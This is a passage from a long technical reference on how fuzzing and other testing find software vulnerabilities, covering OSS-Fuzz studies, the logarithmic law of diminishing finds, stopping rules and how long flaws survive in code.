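Fuzzing has to find a new flaw quickly to catch it before release, and two studies of Google's OSS-Fuzz differ widely on how quickly this happens. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs in 316 projects, reported between 2016 and 2020. The median time was 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection and 5.3 days from detection to a fix. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, started from 44,102 reports and found a median of 324 days between the change that introduced a bug and its fix. For a project that releases monthly, the first result suggests that developers fix many new bugs before users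 receive them, while the second suggests that most bugs reach users.

The studies used different methods to estimate when each bug was introduced. Ding and Le Goues used the range of changes that ClusterFuzz had identified by retesting old versions. This method can't date a bug to before ClusterFuzz's records of the project begin, so a bug written in 2010 may appear years younger than it is. Keller and colleagues looked up when the lines altered by each fix were last changed before it. By this method, 47% of the bugs were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report.

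Their method can also err in the other direction, making a bug look older than it is. When a recent change makes old code elsewhere unsafe, and the developer repairs the old code, the method gives the bug the old code's date. They could also trace only 8,114 of the reports, fewer than a fifth. Fuzzers probably find many new mistakes within days where a good fuzz target already runs the changed code, but find other flaws only months or years later, after someone improves the testing. That would make the two results compatible.

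The time taken to find a bug also varied by type, with a median of 32 days for inputs that made a program run too long. Finding a bug early helps only if somebody fixes it, and developers had not fixed 22% of the bugs in Ding and Le Goues's data, including 86% of those that the test input did not reliably reproduce. Some bugs occurred so often that they kept the fuzzer from reaching the code beyond them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, versus 4 for comparable bugs, although fixing them would have improved later testing.

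Most of the bugs were not serious vulnerabilities. About 52% mainly caused programs to crash, hang or run out of memory, while 2% were buffer overruns of a kind that can let an attacker run code. Ding and Le Goues could link only 98 of the 23,907 bugs to a CVE. Even if they missed some links, public vulnerability counts leave out nearly all of these bugs.

Keller and colleagues compared the bugs Google's fuzzer found with the CVEs recorded for the same projects, and only 9.2% of the bugs matched the CVEs in type. They conclude that fuzzing covers a narrower range of vulnerabilities than one might expect. The figure is weak evidence for this, because it is a share of all the bugs the fuzzer found, many of which were not vulnerabilities. The share of the CVEs that a fuzzer could have found would be more useful.

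### The burst after enrolment

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. A session usually corresponds to one day's test of a project. They calculated the share of projects in which each successive session found a bug:

| Session | Projects in which it found a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
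| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The early finds were mostly bugs that had been in the code before the project joined. At one session a day, the later rate means that fuzzing finds something in an average project on about eight days a year. Zhu and Böhme give much higher rates: 2 to 3 bugs a day at first and 3 to 4 a week afterwards. Those rates probably describe the largest and busiest projects, since the 316 projects in Ding and Le Goues's data averaged only 76 bugs each over more than four years.

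As the rate of discovery declines, each further bug takes more fuzzing to find, but the rate doesn't fall to zero because developers keep changing the code. Keller and colleagues found that reports became less frequent over time in 94.6% of projects. When they excluded bugs that predated the project's enrolment, the share fell to 51.9%, about what would be expected by chance if there were no trend. Fuzzing evidently clears a backlog of old bugs, but it's less clear that it leads developers to make fewer mistakes. The projects were growing, though, so a steady number of new bugs could still mean fewer per line.

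Fuzzing often finds another burst of bugs after someone improves the harness. Görz and colleagues compared the week before each of thousands of harness updates with the week after, and found significantly more bugs per changed line afterwards. Some of these bugs were presumably already there, in code that the fuzzer could not reach before the update.

In Shirai and colleagues' data, sessions were also more likely to find a bug when coverage rose or fell than when it stayed the same. Coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug and 21% of those that did not, and it fell in 28% and 18% respectively. A fall often means that developers have added code that the fuzzer does not yet run, which is also when new bugs are likely.

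In Shirai and colleagues' data, the correlation between the number of fuzzing sessions and coverage within a typical project is almost zero (0.006), which gives reason to doubt their conclusion that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage. The median coverage across all projects does rise with the number of sessions, but this may be partly because better-tested projects have been enrolled longer. In the encryption library Mbed TLS, coverage fell almost continuously because the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran hardly changed.

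Time spent fuzzing is therefore a poor measure of how well a project has tested its recent changes. Kato and colleagues trained a model to predict the days on which developers had introduced a vulnerability. The most useful input was the share of newly changed lines that the fuzzer had run. In a simulation, they then based the amount of extra fuzzing on the number of lines changed. This took about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a standard amount.

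### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* examines three projects that had been enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years when researchers found vulnerabilities in them. The causes differed between projects.

In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux computers. Google's OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years, but with only two active fuzz targets, which ran about 19% of its code. The encryption library OpenSSL, by comparison, has 139 fuzz targets. The researcher suspects that many developers treat enrolment as a formality and assume that Google will take care of the rest.

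Poppler, which reads PDF files, had 16 fuzz targets and above-average coverage of about 60%. The vulnerability was in DjVuLibre, a separate library for an older document format, so better tests of Poppler's own code would not have found it. Ubuntu's document viewer includes both libraries, but OSS-Fuzz's build of Poppler left DjVuLibre out. An attacker could use the vulnerability to take over a computer by persuading its user to open one malicious file.

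The third project, Exiv2, reads and writes the information stored with photographs, such as the date and camera settings. Fuzzing had found several vulnerabilities in it, but after it had been enrolled for over three years, researchers reported others in the code that writes files. People who test media software tend to concentrate on the code that reads files, because an attacker can obviously supply a malicious one. But many websites and programs also convert images automatically, which can expose the file-writing code to attack.

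GitHub chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such gaps are. Görz and colleagues studied 342 projects and found that coverage was usually quite stable for years, even when nobody updated the harness. About 5% of fuzz targets lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. These results exclude harnesses that had stopped working altogether. Daily coverage reports were missing 18% of the time, mostly because OSS-Fuzz could not build the project.

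A partial failure of fuzzing is harder to notice than a complete one. At the end of 2022, some of the fuzz targets for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped building because of a problem with OpenSSL. The others still worked, so fuzzing seemed to continue as usual. The developers took about a year to notice and fix the problem.

Fuzzing would miss some vulnerabilities even with complete coverage. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number the sender chooses. The fuzzer ran the line with this division 1,910 times without trying 4,312, the only value that causes a division by zero. Coverage couldn't guide the fuzzer to that value, because the line had already run.

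Other flaws need more data or time than fuzzers normally allow. One in the library libxml2 requires an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while AFL, a common fuzzer, limits inputs to 1 megabyte. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers usually give each attempt well under a second. According to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), more than 99% of projects in OSS-Fuzz use the same fuzzer, libFuzzer, either alone or with others. Many of them therefore probably miss the same flaws, even with more hours of the same testing. GitHub recommends other methods for finding flaws that need so much data or time, including having people read the code.

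AI can take over some of the work that has limited fuzzing. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that AI models have been writing and improving fuzz targets since 2023, which helped OSS-Fuzz find new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. In July 2026 Google also began attaching AI-written fixes to some reports. Kilian and Ingram still consider fuzzing necessary, because it produces almost no false alarms and costs far less than having the best AI models repeatedly search large bodies of code.

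### Checking Chrome's changes with AI

Google now also uses two of its AI systems, Big Sleep and CodeMender, to check all changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026, they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including a critical one.

Other AI models check each change before developers can add it to the main copy of the code. They suggest safer ways to handle memory and flag pointers to memory that the program has already freed. They also look for small changes that would make sound code elsewhere unsafe. A fuzzer can find such a problem only after someone has built the new version, and only if it generates an input that triggers the problem. Google has not published how many vulnerabilities these earlier checks prevent.

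Twenty in a month is nearly twice the rate in early 2012, when Google caught 44 vulnerabilities before release in about four months, or 11 a month. Developers may also be introducing more vulnerabilities now, so the share that Google catches could have risen or fallen. To calculate that share for May 2026, Google would have to trace every vulnerability found later and count those that came from that month's changes. It has not said how many of the 1,072 security bugs it fixed in Chrome 149 and 150 came from recent changes. A flaw introduced in May 2026 that stays hidden as long as the 13-year-old one would not be counted until 2039.

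## Why does each additional vulnerability cost more to find?

Some flaws cause a failure on one test in a thousand, others on one in a billion. Testers find the easy ones first, so each new flaw tends to take more testing to find than the one before. Experiments with fuzzers suggest that the number of flaws found grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests. If testers find 20 flaws while going from 1,000 tests to 10,000, they should expect to find 20 more by 100,000 tests and another 20 by a million. A vendor can therefore test heavily before release and still leave many flaws for others to find, if they test far more.

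### Fuzzing almost 300 programs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers on 294 open-source programs:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from a Google test suite, each with a known vulnerability | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 others | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 |

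The runs took more than four years of processor time, over half of it on libxml2. Böhme and Falk removed the developers' sample files for the OSS-Fuzz programs, because with those files the fuzzer often stopped making progress soon after it started. Their results therefore apply better to fuzzing from scratch than to testing a project that has been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

They simulated large numbers of machines by rescaling time. If one machine took six hours to produce a crash, they assumed that eight would have taken 45 minutes. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead.

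They then plotted the additional finds against the logarithm of the number of machines. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line explained 98.8% of the variation in the number of runs that crashed and over 99% of the variation in the amount of code covered. For the known vulnerabilities in the test suite, it explained 97% to 99%.

Böhme and Falk drew two main laws from these results:

- Finding more flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If one extra flaw takes twice as many machines, two take four times as many and three take eight times as many.
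- Finding the same flaws sooner takes only proportionately more machines. Twice as many machines need half the time.

There is good evidence that the effort needed to find each additional vulnerability grows exponentially, but it covers a narrow range. The OSS-Fuzz results extend only from one machine to eight, and over three doublings several other slowly rising curves would fit almost as well. The 90-day runs on libxml2, equivalent to 2,880 machines working for 45 minutes, cover a much wider range, and their finds followed one straight line and then another with a different slope. For some of the other programs tested with AFL, progress was even slower than logarithmic. In the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight.

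The law about speed is an assumption. Böhme and Falk report that 512 machines would cut the time needed to crash 166 runs from 5 hours 55 minutes to under a minute, but this is the original time divided by 512. When they ran fuzzers side by side on up to 32 machines, those that didn't share their useful inputs did little better than fuzzers that ignored coverage. Adding real machines may therefore speed up fuzzing less than the law implies.

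### Where the logarithm comes from

The simple model at the start of this reference gave every flaw the same chance of discovery. Now let flaw i have its own probability p_i of causing a failure on any one test. The chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

If a flaw causes a failure on one test in 1,000, ten tests have a 1% chance of finding it, 1,000 tests have a 63% chance, and 10,000 tests are almost certain to find it. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for the number of tests, the chance of finding the flaw stays near zero, climbs steeply around 1,000 tests and then stays near one. In a talk for Never Work in Theory, Böhme explains that the curves for many flaws, each climbing at a different point, add up to something close to a straight line.

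The line is straight if the probabilities lie evenly on a logarithmic scale. There are then as many flaws with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Let c be the number of flaws in each range over which p changes by a factor of e, about 2.72. A tenfold range contains 2.3c flaws, and a very narrow range of width dp contains (c/p) dp. The rest follows in five steps:

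1. For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). The next test therefore has a chance of about p × e^(−pn) of being the first to trigger a given flaw.
2. Multiplying this by the number of flaws, (c/p) dp, gives c × e^(−pn) dp. The p cancels because rarer flaws are less likely to turn up but proportionately more numerous.
3. Adding up over all values of p gives a rate of new finds of c/n.
4. Adding up that rate from one number of tests to a larger one gives c times the logarithm of their ratio, so total finds grow as c ln n plus a constant.
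5. If people run M further tests after the first n, they find about c ln(n + M) − c ln n, or **c ln(1 + M/n)**, more flaws.

These formulas hold after testers have found the easiest flaws and before they start to run out of the hardest. Böhme and Falk got a nearly straight line when they simulated 1,000 flaws with probabilities spread evenly over 32 doublings, and the steep single curve when they simulated only one flaw.

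Even when the testing required grows exponentially, finding one more flaw can take only a small percentage increase. Testers must multiply their total testing by e^(1/c) to find it. If c is 1, they need 2.7 times as many tests. If c is 10, they need only 10.5% more, which many vendors would be willing to pay for.

### How much a vendor gains by doubling its tests

Suppose a vendor runs n tests before release, fixes what it finds, and outsiders then run M tests of the same kind. The table shows what happens to the outsiders' finds if the vendor doubles n and they still run M:

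| Outside tests per original vendor test | Outsiders' finds | Outsiders' finds after the vendor doubles its tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69c | 0.41c | 42% |
| 10 | 2.4c | 1.8c | 25% |
| 100 | 4.6c | 3.9c | 15% |
| 1,000 | 6.9c | 6.2c | 10% |

If outsiders have a thousand times a vendor's search power, the vendor would need to run about 33 times as many tests to halve the number of flaws found after release. The extra tests are still useful, because each doubling finds another 0.69c flaws, and outsiders searching this hard would otherwise have found nearly all of them. The percentage reduction is small because outsiders find so many other flaws.

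One of Böhme and Falk's examples appears to contain an error. They imagine that Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds five new critical flaws. They estimate that an attacker with twice that many machines would have about a 15% chance, or less, of finding another. But five flaws from a hundredfold increase gives a c of 5/ln 100, or 1.09. One more doubling should then produce 1.09 × ln 2, or 0.75 flaws on average. If the flaws are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 53%.

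The 15% seems to be ln 2/ln 100, the share of a hundredfold increase that one doubling represents on a log scale. Multiplying it by the five flaws gives 0.75 flaws per doubling. Böhme and Falk do include the five in their next estimate, that an attacker with 100 times Google's machines would find up to five flaws. At only 0.15 flaws per doubling, that attacker would find one.

Even 0.75 is probably too low, because it is right only if the attacker first repeats all of Google's tests. An attacker who generates new random inputs repeats very few of those tests. The attacker's 5 million machines then add to Google's 2.5 million, which triples the total and gives an expected 1.09 × ln 3, or 1.2 flaws.

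### The same pattern in ordinary failures

Engineers had seen this pattern decades earlier. In 1984 Adams reported that the chance of a failure on the t-th test of IBM's mainframe operating systems fell as k/t, for some constant k. This was puzzling because the chance that any single bug survives t tests falls exponentially, which is much faster.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball gave an explanation they had first presented in 1996. Using methods from the physics of heat, they argued that many exponential curves add up to k/t in a large system, and that the number of remaining bugs falls as N₀ − k log t, where N₀ is the starting number. They also concluded that the bugs' failure rates must be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over the range that testing can reach. The two formulas are the ones derived above,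 with k in place of c.

The k/t pattern can't hold for every system, though Brady and colleagues present it as a general property of large ones. If all the bugs in a program were equally easy to trigger, the failure rate would fall exponentially, however many there were. The pattern requires some bugs to be much harder to trigger than others, and Adams's data are better evidence for that than the physics is.

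One consequence is that engineers must usually test software for at least as long as they want it to run between failures, so software that runs for 10,000 hours between failures usually needs 10,000 hours of testing or more. Brady and colleagues also observed that a team of testers improves a program quickly and soon reaches diminishing returns, yet the next tester often finds important bugs straight away. A new tester tries different inputs, which may often trigger bugs that the first team rarely saw. Brady and colleagues recommend having different testers work at the same time instead of one after another.

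Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give an upper limit that holds for any spread of difficulty. A flaw that causes λ failures per hour has a chance of e^(−λT) of surviving T hours of testing. On average, it therefore contributes λ × e^(−λT) failures per hour afterwards. If λ is large, testers have almost certainly removed the flaw, and if λ is small, it seldom causes a failure. The contribution is greatest when λ is 1/T, and it is then 1/(eT). A program that began with N flaws will therefore fail at an expected rate of at most

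N/(eT)

For a program with 100 flaws and 10,000 hours of testing, the limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. If the same flaws were spread evenly over a millionfold range of failure rates, the c/n formula would give about a fifth of that rate. In both cases, doubling the testing halves the rate.

The limit also applies to the chance of running for a further period without failure. A program with one flaw at the start has at least a 75% chance of running without failure for as long again as the testing lasted. With five flaws, that minimum drops to 24%.

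Bishop and Bloomfield assume that testers fix each flaw the first time it causes a failure, that no fix affects other flaws, and that later use resembles the tests. The last assumption is reasonable for a power station's control software but poor for a browser under attack, because attackers look for inputs that neither testers nor ordinary users have tried.

### A bell curve instead of a flat line

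Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale. A program reaches a given piece of code only after a series of decisions, each with its own probability, and multiplying many such probabilities tends to produce this distribution.

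Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on a program of more than 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency. The rates at which its blocks of code ran were close to a log-normal distribution, although blocks that ran exactly once per test were more common than the distribution predicted. The failure rates of the program's known faults also roughly matched the prediction, but Bishop and Bloomfield measured only 28 faults. They cite earlier work by Mullen, who found that a log-normal distribution fitted Adams's IBM data better than the power law Adams had used.

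This is roughly consistent with c ln n if the bell is wide enough. In Mullen's analysis of IBM and Stratus operating systems, the standard deviation was between 2.6 and 3.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. If it is 3, about two-thirds of the flaws have failure rates within a 400-fold range, and flaws at either end of that range are 61% as dense as at the peak. Logarithmic growth is therefore a fair approximation while testing increases a few hundredfold. Over a much wider range, each doubling of testing would at first find more flaws than the one before, and later fewer.

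### Estimating the chance of another find

Testers can estimate the chance that the next test will find something new without knowing how the flaws are distributed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, adapted a method that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. It rests on the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next test finds something new ≈ f₁/n

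Here f₁ is the number of different flaws that the n tests have triggered exactly once. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million tests and triggered 20 flaws once each and others more than once. The estimated chance that the next test triggers a new flaw is 20 in a million, so the fuzzer should need about 50,000 more tests to find one.

The estimate works because flaws seen only once are nearly as rare as those not yet seen. The expected value of f₁ is almost equal to n × Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n, where the sum is the chance of a new find. If the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that chance is c/n, so f₁ should stay close to c however long the test runs. Testers can check this by tracking f₁. If it stays level, the logarithmic law is holding, and if it falls steadily, the flaws within the fuzzer's reach are running out.

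If the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, f₁ for vulnerabilities is zero and the tester can learn little from it. Böhme suggests counting paths through the program instead. The chance of finding a new path then serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a vulnerability.

Böhme tested several such estimates on six programs, which AFL fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months, and their errors shrank as the tests accumulated. Early forecasts could be far off. After ten minutes of fuzzing the image library libjpeg-turbo, Böhme's method predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. The method assumes that each flaw or path keeps the same probability, whereas AFL changes the probabilities by building on inputs that reach new code. This mattered less later in the run. After ten hours, the method predicted 96.9% coverage at the 20-hour point,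 and the true figure was 97.1%.

The estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer could generate. An estimate of one in a billion means this fuzzer will rarely find anything new, but an attacker using another method may still find something on the first day.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose applying the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release, to estimate the share of users who will encounter an unknown flaw. The estimate is an upper limit only on average, although they call it a conservative one. In their simulation with 20 equally common flaws and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of trials.

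For security, ordinary users are also the wrong people to sample. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten flaws in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. An attacker, however, may find a flaw in the obscure menu just as useful.

### When should a vendor stop?

*Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, a two-part article by a Microsoft data scientist, derives the same general formula for S(n) and uses it to decide how long to fuzz. A vendor should continue until finding and handling the next flaw would cost more than leaving it in the product. The cost of leaving it is the cost of responding to a vulnerability after release, multiplied by the chance that the vendor will have to.

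A vendor can use the logarithmic law to set its testing budget. After n tests, finding the next flaw takes about n/c more tests. If V is the net saving from finding a flaw early, the vendor should stop when n/c tests cost V. By then it will have spent c × V in total, which is $500,000 if c is 10 and V is $50,000.

An attacker who could gain $500,000 from each flaw, using the same tools at the same cost, would have reason to keep searching until the combined search was ten times as large as the vendor's alone. The attacker would find about 23 flaws (10 × ln 10) that the vendor had sensibly decided not to look for. Microsoft's data scientist also expected state-sponsored groups to search past the point where a profit-seeking vendor stops.

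Other researchers have proposed stopping rules that don't need a value for each flaw. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes one that ends testing when the fuzzer no longer reaches new code of a kind that may be vulnerable. This saves computing time, but a vendor can't use it to decide whether further testing would be worth the money.

### When the law fails

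The benefit of early testing depends heavily on how flaws vary in difficulty. Suppose again that outsiders run 1,000 times as many tests as the vendor, and that the vendor then doubles its own testing. If the flaws' difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, outsiders later find 10% fewer flaws. If all flaws are equally easy to find and the vendor's original tests had caught 63% of them, outsiders find 63% fewer, because they would have found every flaw that remained.

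Rare flaws can also be more numerous than the even spread implies. Brady and colleagues report that in the IBM data, the density of the more easily triggered bugs was proportional to 1/p^1.5 instead of 1/p. The number of flaws found then grows with the square root of the number of tests, and doubling the vendor's tests reduces the number found later by only 1.3%. The IBM bugs that were harder to trigger followed 1/p, which suggests that the logarithmic law describes a program better after the first stage of testing.

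Fuzzing results alone may not show which distribution is right. Microsoft's data scientist found that a formula with a single group of equally easy-to-find bugs fitted real results reasonably well, and that one with three such groups fitted nearly perfectly. Both formulas imply that the fuzzer eventually stops finding new bugs. But the three-group formula has six adjustable numbers, enough to imitate a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising, over a wide range. The scientist also warned that a large group of much rarer bugs would not show up in the results until the fuzzer had run long enough to start finding them. Forecasts far beyond the existing tests are therefore unreliable whichever formula one uses.

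A new search method can end the pattern at once, because each p_i depends on how people search as well as on the program. The scientist described how, the day after a sophisticated fuzzer had run many millions of tests, someone found many more bugs with a new five-line fuzzer. Running twelve different fuzzers for a month should therefore find more bugs than running one for a year. The M in c ln(1 + M/n) counts only searches of the same kind as the vendor's, so the formula can greatly underestimate what outsiders with better tools will find.

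The pattern also fails when new code adds flaws during the search. In Shirai and colleagues' data on OSS-Fuzz, the second fuzzing session found a bug in 20% of projects. If the rate had fallen as c/n, the 26th session would have found a bug in about 1.5% of projects, but it found one in 4.9%. The comparison is rough because a session that found several bugs counts only once. Still, a vendor that keeps changing its product should expect the rate of new finds to level off well above zero.

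If code doesn't change and has a finite number of flaws, logarithmic growth can't continue forever. If the rarest flaw causes a failure on one test in a billion, a fuzzer will have found nearly everything within its reach after several billion tests. In 2008 Microsoft engineers reported on fuzzing more than 250 Windows Vista components that read files. Most of the components that crashed at all did so within about 500,000 tests, but one fuzzer was still finding new bugs after 27 million.

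Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes, based on a theorem that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. The theorem implies that no tool can list all the vulnerabilities in every program, but it doesn't show that any particular program has an endless number of them. Engineers have proved some small programs free of whole classes of error.

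## Does fixing vulnerabilities use up the supply?

If a product's code never changed, every fix would leave attackers one fewer flaw to find. Researchers have disagreed since 2004 about whether this lowers the rate of later discoveries enough to matter. The best evidence is that fixing flaws does deplete the supply in old code, but this takes years, and new code introduces flaws that replace many of those fixed.

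### Rescorla's case against routine bug hunting

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued at a workshop in 2004, and in a journal the next year, that the effort spent on finding flaws in released software might not be paying off. Publishing a fix does some harm, because it tells attackers about the flaw before many users have installed the update. An unpublished flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently. Publishing therefore reduces the total harm only if

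p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, C_pub is the harm from attacks once the flaw is public, and C_priv is the extra harm while only a few attackers know of it. If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, p must be above 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance that somebody finds a particular flaw this year is then the share of all remaining flaws that people find this year. If discoveries stay level for many years, the supply must be very large and p close to zero. If people are using up the supply, discoveries should fall along an exponential curve:

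discoveries per month = (N/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

N is the original number of flaws, t is their age in months, and θ is the average time before somebody finds one.

The data came from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. Rescorla dated each flaw from the release of the earliest version listed as affected, which left 1,391 usable flaws. Discoveries did not decline significantly in any of the four products examined individually: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline in discoveries only for those from 1999.

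Fitting the curve to all the flaws together gave a θ of 48.6 months, so half would be found in about 2.8 years. (Rescorla's text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another.) This method exaggerates the decline, because a study of a few years' reports has little chance of recording the flaws in new products that take longer to find. Even so, Rescorla found little benefit in publishing. If somebody will find every flaw eventually, publishing now mainly brings the harm forward. At a discount rate of 3% a year, publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher, or at least 52% more at a discount rate of 12%.

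The failure to find a decline is weak evidence that there was none. Rescorla had only 39 flaws for FreeBSD 4.0. In the best-fitting curve, the supply halved about every two years, but the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate. Rescorla also had no measure of search effort. Under the logarithmic law in the previous section, people would find the same number of flaws every year if the total search effort doubled every year, even though each flaw was harder to find than the last.

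The argument is also much weaker for work done before release, when there are no users for attackers to harm. Rescorla acknowledges that fixing flaws without disclosing them changes the calculation. Faster updates also lower the required p. If C_priv is 25 and automatic updating cuts C_pub from 100 to 10, the required p falls from 80% to 29%.

### OpenBSD's original code

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine*, dating flaws more carefully than he had. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998.

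The researchers read earlier versions of the source code to find when the faulty code behind each of 140 vulnerabilities first appeared. If they were unsure, they chose the earliest possible date. They counted a flaw as found when somebody reported it or first tried to repair it, whichever came first.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the original code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were also unchanged since the first, so this doesn't mean the old code was worse. The median lifetime of the original flaws was at least 2.6 years, and must be longer if any were still undiscovered when the study ended.

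Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models, and only a logarithmic one fitted and predicted the data acceptably, a result that agrees with the fuzzing experiments. Under that model, people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. This estimate calls for caution because a logarithmic curve keeps rising and so has no natural total.

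Nobody measured the search effort here either, so researchers may have lost interest in the old code. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More effort may have produced more fixes, or more reports may have drawn in more developers.

OpenBSD's users saw a smaller improvement than the figures for the original code suggest. Ozment and Schechter list the version in which each flaw arrived and the version in which it was found, so one can separate the original code from everything added later:

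| Flaws found in | While versions 2.3 to 2.9 were current (3.5 years) | While versions 3.0 to 3.7 were current (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 55 | 32 |
| Later code | 18 | 35 |
| All code | 73 | 67 |

Discoveries per year fell by 49% in the original code but by only 20% across all code. A rise in discoveries in newer code offset nearly half of the improvement.

### How new code refills the stock

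Developers keep adding defects, so Mozilla's statement that defects are finite is true only of the code on any one day. Suppose a product has 1,000 latent vulnerabilities. If searchers find 10% of them each year, and developers fix those but add 100 new ones, the stock stays at 1,000 indefinitely.

The vendor could now double the search, so that people find 20% of the flaws each year. Or it could improve its work before release, so that developers add only 50 new flaws a year:

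| | Double the search: found that year | Flaws left | Halve the new flaws: found that year | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 900 | 100 | 950 |
| Year 5 | 141 | 664 | 83 | 795 |
| Year 10 | 113 | 554 | 69 | 674 |
| Eventually | 100 | 500 | 50 | 500 |

Both policies eventually halve the stock of flaws. Searching does so faster, but the number of flaws found each year first doubles and then returns to its original level. Prevention is slower, but it permanently halves the number of flaws the vendor must fix each year. In the long run, the number found each year depends only on how many flaws developers add.

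In this example every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are very hard to find, they accumulate for much longer, and the stock can keep growing while the yearly count looks stable.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, a follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. Known flaws per line of code fell in both products. The rate in newly added code fluctuated without clearly improving, so developers were not reliably writing safer code than before.

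Part of the overall fall is probably an illusion, because researchers had 22 years to find the flaws in OpenBSD's 1998 release but only months to find those in the last release studied. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws in this study took more than 7.3 years to fix, so many of the flaws in recent releases would not yet be in the data.

### How long flaws stay in the code

Shi and colleagues report median vulnerability lifetimes of 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox, far below the 961 days that Ozment and Schechter found for OpenBSD's original code. Much of the gap may come from how the studies dated vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues dated each one from the most recently written line that its fix changed, while Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest date when in doubt.

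Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tried to avoid both biases in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They collected 5,914 CVEs from 11 open-source projects and averaged the dates of the lines connected with each fix, weighted by how often each date appeared. For 1,171 CVEs whose origins were known, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so the results are useful only as averages over many flaws.

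The average lifetime was about 4.1 years and the median about 3. The averages for individual projects varied widely:

| Project | Average lifetime |
|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years |
| Tcpdump, a network analyser | 8.7 years |

Vulnerability lifetimes closely follow the general age of a project's code, and a flaw can't be older than the code that contains it. Chromium's short average lifetime therefore isn't proof that its developers search better.

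The flaws fixed each year have also become older on average as the projects have aged. If the old flaws were nearly used up, developers would increasingly be fixing recent ones. However, vulnerable code is younger than other code when it is replaced, and in some projects this age gap has widened. This suggests that surviving code does become less vulnerable, which is one argument for using safer languages mainly in new code.

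Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant fall in the lifetimes of memory errors after projects adopted fuzzers. Fuzzing could still be helping, though, because a new fuzzer uncovers a backlog of old flaws, and fixing them raises the average age of the flaws that developers fix.

### The quiet period after a release

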